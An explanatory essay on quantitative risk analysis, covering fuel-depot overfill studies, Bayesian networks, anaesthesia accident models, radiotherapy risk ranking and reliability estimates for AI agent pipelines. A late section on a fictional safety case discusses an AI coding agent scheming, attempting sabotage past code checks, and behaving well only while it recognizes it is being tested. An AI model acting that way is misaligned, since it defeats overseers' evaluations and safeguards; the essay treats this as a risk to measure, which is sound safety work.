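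Treating two alarms as independent when they share an operator can understate the risk threefold. If each alarm fails on 10% of demands and has its own operator, who also fails 10% of the time, each layer fails on 19% of demands and both fail together on 0.19 × 0.19 = 3.6%. If one operator answers both alarms and either responds to both or to neither, protection fails when the operator fails or when both alarms do, which is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9% of demands. Chambers and colleagues recommended the cruder correction of ignoring one of the layers, which gives 19%. This overestimates the risk, which is the safer error, and the analyst does not have to model the overlap.

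Some companies calculated a very low risk of overfill before they counted any protection layers. One estimated how often a ship carrying too much petrol would overfill a particular tank. It started with four deliveries a year and multiplied by 0.001 for a failed check of the cargo, 0.01 for wrong documents, 0.75 for the operator monitoring the transfer, 0.001 for a second person watching the gauge, and 1/9 for the chance that this tank was the one affected. The result was one overfill in 300 million years. Chambers and colleagues pointed out that both people watching the transfer appeared to depend on the same gauge as the first protection layer, which the company credited separately.

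The weakest estimates were those for human error. Most companies copied them from tables of suggested values in the standard without showing that they fitted the site. One company took some from a worked example that used made-up figures to illustrate the method. Yet the same company also used a structured method for estimating human error, and concluded that staff would miscalculate the free space in a tank 4.8% of the time. Another company assumed 0.1% for much the same task. Across the 15 studies, the total frequency of initiating events ranged from about once in 4,300 years to 12 times a year, a factor of 50,000. The highest figure covers 192 deliveries a year and the lowest covers 14, but this difference explains only a little of the gap.

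It is hard to tell which of these figures is closer to the truth. Chambers and colleagues thought the company with the highest total might have been too pessimistic about its staff, but was too optimistic about its equipment and the chance that a vapor cloud would ignite. With values they considered more realistic, the calculated frequency of the accident rose from once in 2,600 years to once in 125 years. Only one of the 15 studies tested how much its conclusion depended on an uncertain input.

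The studies' recommendations were better than their calculations. Eleven of them advised the operator to install protection built to the standard, typically with automatic closure of the import valve, and Chambers and colleagues agreed because the numbers were so uncertain. With an automatic valve, nobody needs to know how often a tired supervisor misses an alarm. The valve still needs maintenance, though, and maintenance was the problem with the switch at Buncefield.

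### What a Bayesian network adds

LOPA cannot take into account that a gauge has stuck for the fourteenth time. Fault trees share this weakness. *Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis* (Ferdous, Khan and colleagues, 2011) notes that analysts traditionally give each event in fault and event trees a single fixed probability and make a fixed assumption about how events depend on each other. *Safety analysis in process facilities* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2011) compares fault trees with Bayesian networks and criticizes the trees' static structure and poor handling of uncertainty.

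The same group then converted a larger diagram, the bow-tie, into a Bayesian network and published the method in a 2013 paper. A bow-tie has a fault tree on the left, showing the causes of an event such as a petrol leak, and an event tree on the right, showing its possible consequences. *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches*, a doctoral thesis (Khakzad Rostami, 2012), also describes the conversion. The method converts the fault tree as Bobbio and Portinale had shown, then adds a variable for each safety barrier and a final variable with one state for each outcome. In a simple petrol example, the final variable's table gives the outcome for every combination of leak and ignition.

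An analyst who puts causes and barriers into one network can model the links between them. Khakzad Rostami's thesis does this for oil-well blowouts, which begin when fluid from the surrounding rock enters the well. In that model, one cause of the inflow shares a common cause with failure of the equipment that detects it. Another cause is linked in the same way to failure of the well's casing, which is also a barrier against a blowout. An analyst who credited detection and casing as independent layers in a LOPA study would miss both links. The thesis also updates the probabilities using warning events from five weeks of drilling.

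Suppose, as an invented example, that one contractor maintains both the gauge and the switch at a depot like Buncefield, and that one contractor in five does poor work. Each device fails on 30% of demands if the contractor is poor and on 5% if the contractor is good. The overall failure rate for each device is then 10%, as in a typical LOPA study. The analyst draws arrows from the contractor's quality to both devices and enters the gauge's failures as evidence.

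| Evidence | Probability that the contractor is poor | Probability that the switch fails on demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| The gauge has failed once | 60% | 20% |
| The gauge has failed on two separate demands | 90% | 27.5% |

The 60% in the second row is the chance of a poor contractor and a failed gauge together (0.2 × 0.3 = 6%) divided by the overall chance of a failed gauge (10%). The chance that the switch fails is then 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. A LOPA study would keep it at 10% however often the gauge failed. In the network, a stuck gauge is therefore a reason to inspect the switch, even though the two devices share no parts.

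The analyst can also revise the gauge's own failure rate. Suppose the original estimate of 0.1 failures a year is treated as equivalent to one failure in ten years of records. Adding the 14 failures in 102 days gives 15 failures in 10.3 years, or about 1.5 a year. That is 15 times the original estimate but still far below the recent rate of 50 a year, because the calculation includes ten earlier years with only one failure. After so many recent failures, it would be more sensible to conclude that the older records describe a different kind of gauge.

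Either revision would have been unlikely at Buncefield, because the failures were missing from the defect log. No one would have drawn a branch for the padlock either, since no one at the site knew what it was for. A general variable for maintenance quality could have accounted for some of what people there did not know, but only if the analyst had thought to connect it to both devices.

### Seven teams and one ammonia store

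Different analysts can also reach very different results for the same plant. In the EU-funded ASSURANCE project (1998 to 2001), seven teams from a regulator, four research institutes, a university and a consultancy assessed one ammonia storage site with a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurized tanks, pipelines, and arms for unloading ships and trucks. The teams received the same documents and could visit once. Six of them estimated how often each of eleven accidents would happen. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares the results. After the first round, the teams repeated the exercise with common assumptions, such as pipe lengths and the number of deliveries.

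| Accident | Lowest and highest estimates per million years | Highest ÷ lowest | Highest ÷ lowest with common assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe ruptures | 0.02 to 400 | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch distribution pipe ruptures | 0.034 to 230 | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 4.1 to 5,800 | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 0.15 to 3,700 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
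| Truck's tank ruptures | 0.0015 to 0.23 | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes was over what to count. For the main feed pipe, one team assessed 10 meters and another 1,000. Only some teams allowed for the hours when a pipe was not in use. The teams also took failure rates from different databases, or different rates from the same database, and disagreed about whether to include valves and causes such as outside impact.

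Lauridsen and colleagues write that shared assumptions reduced the spread in the teams' estimates to a factor of between 10 and 100, except for the truck's unloading arm. But in their own figures, the highest estimate was still more than 200 times the lowest in four of the eleven cases. For the truck's tank, the gap widened because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

The highest estimate for the truck's arm came from a team that considered four causes: the arm breaking, the truck moving while connected, a defective flange and a faulty connection. The team found data only for the first and had to guess the other three, which made up most of its total. Lauridsen and colleagues note that without this estimate the spread would shrink to the same range as most of the others. But being an outlier is a poor reason to drop an estimate. The team may have guessed badly, or the other five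 teams may have left out the most common ways for the arm to come loose.

The six teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were most and least likely, as the history of the Reactor Safety Study would suggest. The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident required instead of estimating frequencies, and got nearly the opposite order. Such a count is of little use without an estimate of how often each barrier fails. The team ranked a rupture of the truck's tank among the most likely accidents because one or two failures were enough to cause it, while the other six had originally ranked it among the least likely. It ranked the accident involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely because that required four failures, although several of the other teams ranked it at or near the top.

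The teams also differed on what would happen in an accident. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some assumed that all the ammonia would escape at once, others that the outer concrete wall would contain it, and one that 40% of the roof would fail. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier exercise on system reliability in which each team's error range was much narrower than the differences between teams. A team's error range is therefore a poor guide to how far another team's answer might be from its own.

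### Two assessments of one AI pipeline

Two teams assessing the coding agent could disagree in the same way even if they had identical test results. Suppose one team counts only the changes that the company cannot undo from a backup, a tenth of all harmful changes, and treats the check and the reviewer as independent. With the earlier invented figures, it would report 0.21 harmful changes per 100,000 tasks. The other team counts every harmful change and allows for actions that are hard to recognize, so it would report about 4.3. The estimates differ by a factor of about 20, although the teams agree on how often the agent proposes harmful changes and how often each safeguard misses them.

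The company can test the independence assumption by giving the same harmful commands to the check and the reviewer and counting how many get past both. Testing can't settle whether a reversible deletion counts as harm, so the company has to decide that itself, and should do so before either team starts. The teams also need to agree on whether to count tasks, commands or attempts, since an agent that retries after a rejection makes several attempts per task. If they compare these choices before they compare totals, they can see which differences reflect real uncertainty about the pipeline.

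Close agreement between the teams would not be enough either. Nine of the 15 fuel-storage studies gave at least one layer a failure probability of exactly 19%. Chambers and colleagues found that companies usually took the two 10% figures behind this number from the standard, with no evidence from their own sites. Two AI teams that take a miss rate from the same published test will also agree, even if the agent's real work is nothing like that test.

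## Medicine: a risk model of anaesthesia accidents, from clinician to hospital

The fuel-storage studies usually assumed that a person fails to act on one alarm in ten, whether rested or at the end of an 84-hour week. In the 1990s, a group at Stanford University built a model of anaesthesia accidents in which a doctor's failure rate depends on the doctor's condition, and hospital policy changes how common each condition is.

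Paté-Cornell, the engineer who led the group, had already studied offshore oil platforms. In *Risk Analysis Model Targets Anesthesia Incidents*, she writes that about 95% of the platforms' failure risk came from errors in design, construction or operation, and 5% from huge waves hitting a sound platform. An outside design review could remove 20% of the risk, at a hundredth of the cost of achieving the same reduction with stronger hardware. The study interested David Gaba, an anaesthetist at Stanford's medical school, and he and Paté-Cornell found similar problems in operating rooms.

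*Patient risk in anesthesia* (Paté-Cornell, Murphy and colleagues, 1996) describes the resulting model. It covers healthy patients anaesthetised by a physician in a modern Western hospital. An accident means death or severe brain damage.

### From a disconnected tube to brain damage

During general anaesthesia, a tube carries oxygen and anaesthetic gas from a machine to the patient. Only friction holds the joint together, and it can come apart when someone moves the patient. The airway pressure reading then drops. The anaesthetist has to notice this, find the cause and restore the oxygen supply. Meanwhile the patient runs short of oxygen, then develops an irregular heartbeat or cardiac arrest, and finally suffers brain damage or dies.

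Paté-Cornell's group represented this race with a Markov model, in which a system moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on its present state. The patient can be in any of three conditions from which recovery is still possible, and the response can be in any of ten phases, such as having noticed the pressure reading. These 30 combinations, plus recovery and permanent harm, make 32 states. The model advances in steps of five seconds, so a change that takes 30 seconds on average has a 1 in 6 chance of happening in each step. After 1,000 steps, or about 83 minutes, almost every simulated patient has either recovered or been permanently harmed.

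A cruder version with invented figures shows how much the anaesthetist's speed matters. Suppose each of the patient's three steps towards brain damage takes three minutes on average, and the anaesthetist needs one minute on average to fix the problem. The patient then has a 1 in 4 chance of taking each step before the anaesthetist succeeds, so the chance of harm is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or about 1.6%. If the anaesthetist needs two minutes on average, the chance at each step rises to 2 in 5 and the chance of harm to 6.4%, about four times as high.

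The first level of the model adds up the risk from every kind of initiating event:

P(accident) = Σ P(event) × P(accident given the event)

| Initiating event | Events per 100,000 operations | Chance of an accident | Share of all accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs not ventilated | 81 | 2.1% | 24% |
| Breathing tube disconnected | 72 | 1.8% | 18% |
| Breathing tube placed in the esophagus | 26 | 2.4% | 9% |
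| Overdose of inhaled anaesthetic | 18 | 3.7% | 9% |
| Severe allergic reaction | 12 | 21.6% | 37% |
| Severe hemorrhage | 2.5 | 1.4% | Under 1% |
| Malignant hyperthermia (a rare, dangerous reaction to anaesthetics) | 1.3 | 16% | 3% |

The total is 7.12 accidents per 100,000 operations, or about one in 14,000. The three breathing problems cause half of these because they are common, and allergic reactions cause over a third because they are dangerous. Pure equipment failures add a negligible amount. Many apparent equipment failures were failures to check the equipment.

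### The anaesthetist's condition

The second level divides anaesthetists into ten conditions, nine of them problems. Each condition can change both how often something goes wrong and how quickly the doctor puts it right:

P(accident) = Σ P(condition) × P(event given the condition) × P(accident given the event and the condition)

The sum now runs over every pair of event and condition. The table combines some conditions that have equal risks, and its last column can be calculated from the two before it.

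| Condition | Share of operations | Accidents per 100,000 such operations | Share of all accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problem | 53% | 0.67 | 5.0% |
| Inadequate training | 12% | 13.4 | 22.6% |
| Fatigue | 10% | 8.6 | 12.0% |
| Drug abuse, alcohol abuse or aging | 10% | 10.4 | 14.6% |
| Cognitive or personality problems | 8% | 8.6 | 9.7% |
| Poorly supervised resident (a doctor in specialist training) | 4% | 49 | 27.5% |
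| Severe distraction | 3% | 20.4 | 8.6% |

Fatigue mostly makes a doctor slower to notice a problem. Poorly supervised residents cause more problems, are slower to notice them, and are much slower to diagnose them. These effects multiply, so a doctor who causes three times as many problems and is three times as likely to let each one end in harm has nine times as many accidents. The doctor's condition is therefore a shared cause, like the hard-to-recognize commands that get past both the check and the reviewer. An analyst who multiplied the average event rate by the average chance of failing to correct an event would miss this link.

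### What each policy would achieve

At the third level, a policy changes how common each condition is and leaves everything else alone:

P(accident given the policy) = Σ P(condition given the policy) × P(event given the condition) × P(accident given the event and the condition)

| Policy | Assumed effect | Fewer accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recertification every 3 years | 84% fewer training, aging, cognitive and personality problems | 29% |
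| Recertification every 5 years | 67% fewer of the same problems | 23% |
| One day a year on an anaesthesia simulator | 75% less inadequate training | 16% |
| Supervisor always within two minutes of a resident | 50% less poor supervision | 14% |
| Limits on working hours | 50% less fatigue | 6% |
| Annual medical examination | 75% less aging, 25% less drug and alcohol abuse, 10% less fatigue | 3% |
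| Retirement at 60 | Different doctors for 10% of operations | 3% |
| Simulator tests for residents | 90% fewer cognitive and 50% fewer personality problems | 2% |
| Random alcohol tests | 90% less alcohol abuse | 2% |
| Random drug tests | 95% less drug abuse | 1% |

For example, limiting working hours halves fatigue, which moves 5% of operations from a risk of 8.58 accidents per 100,000 to one of 0.67. That saves 0.05 × 7.91, or about 0.4 accidents per 100,000 operations, which is 6% of 7.12. The strictness of this limit is unclear because Paté-Cornell's group described it as 12 hours per shift in one place and 24 in another.

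The group had expected drug testing to prevent far more accidents. The estimate is low partly because, in the model, a doctor who fails a drug test is replaced by an average colleague, who may well have some other problem, whereas a retrained or rested doctor becomes free of problems. If the replacement were also free of problems, the share of accidents prevented would roughly triple, from 1.3% to 3.9%, which is still far less than for recertification.

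The figures for recertification seem too high. Paté-Cornell's group attributed the 84% to ten rounds of testing and the 67% to six, which is consistent with each test catching one problem in six. But a doctor reaches the tenth test only near the end of a career. If the average practicing doctor had taken five tests, the three-year policy would prevent closer to 20% of accidents than to 29%.

*Anesthesia Patient Risk* (Paté-Cornell, Lakats and colleagues, 1997) recommends closer supervision, simulators for training and recertification, and regular medical examinations. The estimated benefit of the examinations is small, but the 1996 account had already singled them out as probably cheap. The group did not estimate costs, so neither ranking of benefits shows which measures offer the best value for money.

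### How much of this rests on data

The overall risk, based on accident statistics, is roughly one in 10,000 operations. To estimate event rates, the group started with the first 1,000 reports to the Australian Incident Monitoring Study, a voluntary scheme for anaesthetists. Its records included 80 disconnected tubes. Experts judged that doctors reported about 10% of most kinds of event and 20% of allergic reactions, so the group scaled up the counts accordingly. If doctors actually reported 20% of every kind of event, most kinds would be half as common as in the model.

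Nearly everything else came from expert judgment. No statistics existed on how long each stage of an accident takes, so Gaba and a colleague, Steven Howard, estimated the times in group interviews, though they sometimes found it hard to name an average. They and other experts estimated the effects of each condition and policy. The group could check a few of the frequencies, such as the number of residents, against data on the profession. It suggested timing anaesthetists on simulators to test the other estimates, but had not done so.

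The group then compared the model's accident rate with the statistics and had the experts revise their estimates where the two disagreed, so the match is not evidence that the model could have predicted the rate. The match also constrains only the total, which would be the same if the events were half as common and twice as deadly, even though the case for faster diagnosis would then be stronger.

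The estimate for supervision is especially uncertain. The main experts thought that a poorly supervised resident was ten times as likely as the average anaesthetist to put the tube in the esophagus, but several experts from the Australian study doubted this. If such residents were half as dangerous as the model assumes, better supervision would prevent about 8% of accidents instead of 14%. The low rank of working hours is more robust. If fatigue were twice as dangerous as assumed, halving it would still prevent only about 10% of accidents.

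### Radiotherapy and the use of ranks

Radiotherapy clinics have relied on routine checks of their machines, although many treatment errors come from poor communication or procedures. Huq, Fraass and colleagues (2016) recommend in *The report of Task Group 100 of the AAPM* (American Association of Physicists in Medicine) that each clinic analyze its whole treatment process instead. Their example is intensity-modulated radiation therapy, which varies the strength of the beam to fit the tumor.

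The task group drew a map of the process and listed 216 ways a step could fail. Nine members scored each failure from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs, how severe its effects are, and how hard it is to detect. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number, which can range from 1 to 1,000. The members imagined a clinic with no quality checks so they could decide from scratch where checks were needed. The failure with the highest average risk priority number, 388, was misreading the images that show where the tumor is.

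The group then used fault trees to decide where to place the checks. Without checks, an error in any input to a treatment plan can reach the patient through a chain of OR gates. A check adds an AND gate to that chain. One check at the end of the process could cover every input efficiently, but if it failed, nothing else would protect the patient. When it did find an error, staff would have to search for the step that caused it. Huq and colleagues therefore advise clinics to place several checks throughout the process.

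The nine members relied on ranks mainly because hardly anyone had measured how often each step fails or how often staff catch the failure. They often gave the same failure very different scores, but they broadly agreed on which failures were the most and least hazardous, so the ranks were enough to decide where to start. They also separately considered every failure with an average severity of 8 or more, however rare they thought it was.

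A risk priority number is a poor substitute for a probability, though, because the scores rise in equal steps while the probabilities they represent rise by multiples. A failure that occurs in 0.05% of treatments and escapes detection 1% of the time scores 3 × 4 = 12 before multiplying by severity, and reaches the patient in 5 treatments per million. One that occurs in 0.01% of treatments and escapes detection 20% of the time scores 1 × 9 = 9, but reaches the patient in 20 per million. If both were equally severe, the second would rank lower despite being four times as likely to reach a patient.

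Absolute estimates are possible in this field. Huq and colleagues cite a fault tree that Ekaette and colleagues built for their own clinic, using probabilities from expert reviewers. It predicted errors in 0.4% of treatments, and the observed rate was between 0.1% and 0.7%. The match is encouraging for the total, but it does not show that the individual branches were right. Ranking has meanwhile spread. A later task group used the same kind of scoring for its recommendations on photon, electron and proton treatments, according to the International Organization for Medical Physics page *Risk Assessment as a tool in radiation therapy quality assurance*.

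The two medical studies differ on which remedies work best. Huq and colleagues rank physical barriers and interlocks at the top of a list of quality tools and training at the bottom, below double checks and automation. Simulator training and recertification came out best in the anaesthesia model because it included only policies that act on the doctor. The model could not show the benefit of a tube connector that is harder to pull apart, because its policies affect the initiating event only through the doctor's condition.

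### Why medical Bayesian networks stay on paper

Hospitals could use the anaesthesia model just once, to choose a policy. Most medical Bayesian networks are meant to help clinicians with individual patients, which is more demanding. *A comprehensive scoping review of Bayesian networks in healthcare* (Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 papers on such networks from 2012 to 2018 and found no sign that any of the networks was in clinical use.

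Of the 123 papers, 94 reported an accepted test of accuracy, but only six showed that the network worked on data from other times or places. Twelve proposed an interface for clinicians, and only one of those evaluated it. Three studied whether the network might change decisions, and none ran a trial of its impact. Only seven papers published their full probability tables, so other researchers would have struggled to do this work themselves.

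Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian networks in healthcare*, searched 116 of the papers for reasons why hospitals had not adopted the networks. The few developers who discussed barriers blamed poor data, resistance from clinicians, and networks that lacked clinical credibility, accuracy, or evidence that they were beneficial or worked elsewhere. Even fewer linked a barrier to something that might remove it. Because this evidence comes from developers, it is better at showing what they neglected than why hospitals did not use the networks. Some companies may also use such networks without publishing about it.

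Even with an accurate network, a hospital must decide how high a calculated probability should be before staff act on it. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises this question for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A low threshold leads to needless treatment and too many alerts, while a high one delays treatment. A company that used a network to decide which of its agent's commands to hold back would also need to choose a threshold, and to test whether its engineers acted on the result.

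### The three levels in an AI pipeline

| Level | Operating room | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| System | A tube disconnects, and the anaesthetist must restore oxygen in time | The agent proposes a harmful command, and the check or the reviewer must stop it |
| Action | The anaesthetist is rested, tired, untrained or unsupervised | The reviewer is attentive or hurried, and the model version is sound or flawed |
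| Management | Working hours, recertification, supervision | Approvals per hour, access rights, tests before a new model goes into use |

Suppose the reviewer is hurried for 20% of approvals, and misses 60% of harmful commands when hurried and 10% otherwise. The overall miss rate is 20%, as in the earlier example. If the company halves the hurried share by assigning each reviewer fewer approvals, the miss rate falls to 15%. With the earlier figures, and excluding the hard-to-recognize commands, harmful changes fall from 2.1 to 1.6 per 100,000 tasks. The company would have to measure both miss rates, and the evidence on how well people review AI output is a separate subject.

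The language model fits the action level less well than the reviewer does, because a single model version may handle all of a company's tasks, whereas anaesthetists differ from one another. Poor supervision in 4% of operations causes about 2 accidents per 100,000 operations. A 4% chance that a model version is as dangerous as a poorly supervised resident gives the same average per 100,000 tasks, but one release in 25 would cause 49 accidents per 100,000 tasks and the others would cause none from this source. A company that looks only at the average would miss this difference. It can limit the damage by first giving a new version a small share of the work.

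Another difference is that the company replaces its models often. An anaesthetist who passes a test this year will probably be much the same doctor next year, but the company has to repeat its tests with every release, and its old incident reports are a weaker guide to current risk.

The timing also differs, because a patient with a disconnected tube deteriorates over minutes, when a second look can still help, while a command that deletes records may finish in under a second. The Markov model therefore suits harm that grows, such as wrong addresses spreading from the database into invoices and deliveries, where the company can still act in time if it notices early. After an instant deletion, the company can only try to restore the records from a backup before someone needs them.

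In the operating room, the same person can cause problems and has to correct them, so that person's condition affects both how often problems occur and how well they are corrected. In the coding pipeline, the model makes the mistakes and a reviewer has to catch them, so the reviewer's fatigue does not make the model more error-prone. Management decisions may instead affect both. A company under pressure to meet a deadline might deploy a new model after fewer tests and, in the same week, double the number of approvals each reviewer must handle. The network then needs arrows from deadline pressure to both the model's condition and the reviewer's.

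## Three language models voting in a chemical-hazard pipeline

The experts behind the anaesthesia model had to guess how quickly doctors respond to a problem, but the developers of an AI pipeline can run its parts many times and count the failures. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on a pipeline that looks up the official hazards of chemicals. It then uses a Bayesian network to estimate whether three language models voting on the answer would be more reliable than one.

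The European Chemicals Agency lists coded hazard statements for each substance, such as H225 for a highly flammable liquid. The pipeline's first agent finds the agency's page for a substance, the second turns the page into images, and the third reads the codes from the images. The researchers tested only the third agent, using saved copies of the pages. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the codes in the agency's record.

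The reading agent had three versions, built on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Each version read the pages ten times for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol. In the voting system, all three read the same page separately, and the voter keeps every code that at least two of them report. None of these models was among the strongest of 2026, so the method is of more lasting interest than the failure rates.

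The researchers sorted the substances into a class with a single hazard statement, which had two substances, and a class with more than one, which had seven. For the operational profile, they assumed that 20% of real requests would be for the first class and 80% for the second. A company could not sort its own requests this way, because it would need the right answer to know how many statements a substance has. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest sorting by something known beforehand, such as the size of the molecule.

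### Intervals in place of single probabilities

A Bayesian analyst estimates the probability of failure by starting with an assumption about the failure rate, called a prior, and updating it with test results. With few tests, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a model passes seven tests out of seven. If the prior carries the weight of one failure in two earlier tests, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 9, or 11%. If it carries the weight of one failure in 100 earlier tests, the estimate is 1 in 107, or 0.9%. After 70 passes out of 70, the two estimates would be much closer, at 1.4% and 0.6%.

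Tunctürk and colleagues calculated each failure rate under a wide range of priors rather than choosing one, kept the lowest and highest results, and ran the network with both.

| System | Failures with one statement | Failures with several statements | Overall failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.0005 to 0.0361 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 0.0822 to 0.1263 |
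| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 0.3390 to 0.3769 |
| Vote, predicted by the network | – | – | 0.0357 to 0.0620 |
| Vote, measured | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 0.0120 to 0.0499 |

The predicted interval for the vote lies almost entirely above the interval for GPT-5-mini alone. Voting protected the system from its weakest model but did not clearly improve on its best one. The measured interval for the vote is lower than the predicted one but overlaps it. Both come from the same runs, so comparing them only checks consistency.

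The intervals reflect the choice of prior but not chance variation in the test results, so they are easy to misread. Gemini's interval for substances with several statements is 10.2% to 12.9%. By comparison, an ordinary 95% confidence interval for 7 failures in 69 independent tests is about 5% to 20%.

### How the vote can fail

The voter is a piece of software that can itself fail, for example by treating two spellings of one code as different codes. If v is the probability that the voter fails, and m is the probability that at least two of the three models fail, then

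P(system fails) = v + (1 − v) × m

Adding more models cannot make the system fail less often than the voter, the component that combines their votes. Similarly, the coding agent cannot fail less often than the scaffold fault occurs.

If the models fail independently with probabilities a, b and c, then

m = ab + ac + bc − 2abc

For substances with several statements, the low ends of the intervals are 0.0003 for GPT-5-mini, 0.1021 for Gemini and 0.4234 for Qwen. These give m = 0.0434. Nearly all of that is bc, the chance that the two weaker models fail together and outvote the best one. The researchers assumed the voter fails once in 1,000 demands, which raises the total to 0.0443. Weighting this class at 80% and adding the tiny contribution from the other class gives the 0.0357 in the table.

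By the same formula, voting with partners that fail on 10% and 43% of demands lowers a model's failure rate only if the model fails on more than about 8% by itself. GPT-5-mini's failure rate was probably well below that.

Nobody measured how often the voter fails, but if it failed on 5% of demands, the system's interval would rise to 0.0830 to 0.1080. Gemini, the middle model, has an interval of 0.0822 to 0.1263 on its own, so the vote would lose most of its advantage over even that model.

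The vote failed only once, because of a rule that was not in the network. When only two models vote, both must agree. Google's service was unavailable for one Gemini call, and Qwen omitted a code, so the code was missing from the result. Gemini was unavailable for 3 of its 90 calls. At that rate, and with Qwen failing 43% of the time, this rule alone would make the vote fail on about 1.4% of substances with several statements, which is 14 times the failure rate that the researchers assumed for the voter.

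They used a beta factor to account for causes of failure that the models share, such as the prompt or overlapping training data. The beta factor here is the fraction of the best model's failures that come from a cause that makes all three models fail. If a is the best model's failure probability and γ is the beta factor, the shared cause has probability s = γa. They treated the rest of each model's failures as independent, so a model with total failure probability b has an independent failure probability of (b − s) / (1 − s).

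Raising the beta factor from 0 to 1 changes the predicted interval for the vote only from 0.0357–0.0620 to 0.0359–0.0723. The effect is small because GPT-5-mini hardly ever fails, so a cause shared by all three models can explain few failures. The vote depends mainly on whether Gemini and Qwen fail on the same pages, and this beta factor cannot represent a cause that affects only those two.

### Nine substances, not 267 runs

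The table's 267 tests are repeated readings of nine pages. Qwen failed 30 times, ten times on each of three substances, and all of Gemini's failures were on one substance. Repeating a page shows how consistent a model is on that page but provides almost no information about pages the model has not read.

If the 70 runs on substances with several statements were independent, zero failures would rule out failure rates above 4.2% at 95% confidence. But the runs cover seven substances, and zero failures in seven rules out only rates above 35%.

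When Tunctürk and colleagues repeated their analysis with each substance counted once, the interval for GPT-5-mini widened to 0.0038–0.3351, and the predicted interval for the vote widened to 0.0484–0.4066. These intervals overlap so much that the tests cannot show which system is more reliable. Even the nine substances may not be nine fair tests of reading, because the researchers did not choose them at random and the models may have memorized some of the codes from their training data.

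There are also too few substances to judge whether the models fail independently. Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run, whereas about three such runs would be expected if their failures were independent. But Gemini failed on one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so there was a 4 in 7 chance that their failures would fall on different substances by luck. If Gemini's difficult substance had been among Qwen's three, the vote would have failed on about 10% of the runs in this class.

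### What it would take to support 1 in 40,000

Safety arguments can set limits far below what tests of this size could confirm. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) drafted such an argument for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work beside people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. The argument's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm means a death, more than one casualty or a loss of over $10 million.

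Barrett and colleagues allot half of this 1 in 10,000 limit to harm from human malice. They split the other half equally between mistakes and scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues a goal that the company does not share, so each has a limit of 1 in 40,000. The limits add up correctly only if every accident belongs to exactly one of these three causes. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive the 1 in 10,000 from anything.

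Suppose the company wanted to support one of the 1 in 40,000 limits by testing alone. If the probability of failure in one trial is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that p is below the limit, a run without failures must have at most a 5% chance of happening when p equals the limit:

(1 − 1/40,000)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1/40,000) ≈ 119,828

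The number of trials needed is close to 3 divided by the limit, a shortcut that works for any small probability. A single failure would raise that number to about 190,000.

The limit applies to three months of use, so each trial is a three-month deployment, and 120,000 trials would take 30,000 years of operation. Testing individual tasks does not make this easier. If the agent completes 1,000 tasks in three months, the limit becomes about 1 in 40 million per task, and the company would need about 120 million tasks without a failure.

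The trials must also represent real use. This may be impossible for scheming, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well until the test is over. Barrett and colleagues list this among the objections to their argument.

A company can reduce the number of trials by testing its safeguards separately. The RobotCorp argument relies on checks of the agent's code and on physical limits built into the robots. It also includes a claim that the model is unable to scheme, which Barrett and colleagues expect to drop. Suppose the agent attempts sabotage once every three months, and the code checks and physical limits each fail on 1 attempt in 200. If these failures are independent, both safeguards fail on 1 attempt in 40,000. About 600 trials of each safeguard without a failure would support its 1-in-200 figure.

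The saving depends on the two safeguards failing independently. A weakness that defeated both on 1 attempt in 1,000 would cause failures at 40 times the limit, yet 600 trials of either safeguard would have a 55% chance of missing it. The engineers would need a physical reason to believe that the two cannot fail together, such as a motor too weak to injure anyone whatever the software does.

### Errors that pass from one agent to the next

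The three voting models all received a correct copy of the page. In real use, the agent before them might cut off codes at the bottom of the page. All three models would then omit those codes and agree on a wrong answer. A loop-free network can represent this with one more variable and an arrow from it to each model. If that agent cut off codes on 2% of pages, the system would fail on at least 2% of pages.

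Later agents can also correct earlier mistakes. Suppose one agent is wrong 10% of the time, and the next is wrong 5% of the time when it receives correct work and 60% of the time when it receives wrong work. The second agent's overall error rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. An OR gate, which allows for no corrections, would give 14.5%.

Donaldson, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Propagation for Agentic RAG Pipelines*, tested an OR gate in a network that updates while a pipeline answers a question. One agent plans the search, another judges the evidence and a third writes the answer. On the HotpotQA benchmark, the network was slightly better at telling wrong answers from right ones than the third agent's confidence score. On StrategyQA, it was slightly worse and greatly overestimated the risk. Its predicted failure probabilities differed from the observed failure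 rates by almost 50 percentage points on average. The first two agents' scores were worse than chance at picking out wrong answers on that benchmark, and an OR gate cannot give unreliable scores less weight.

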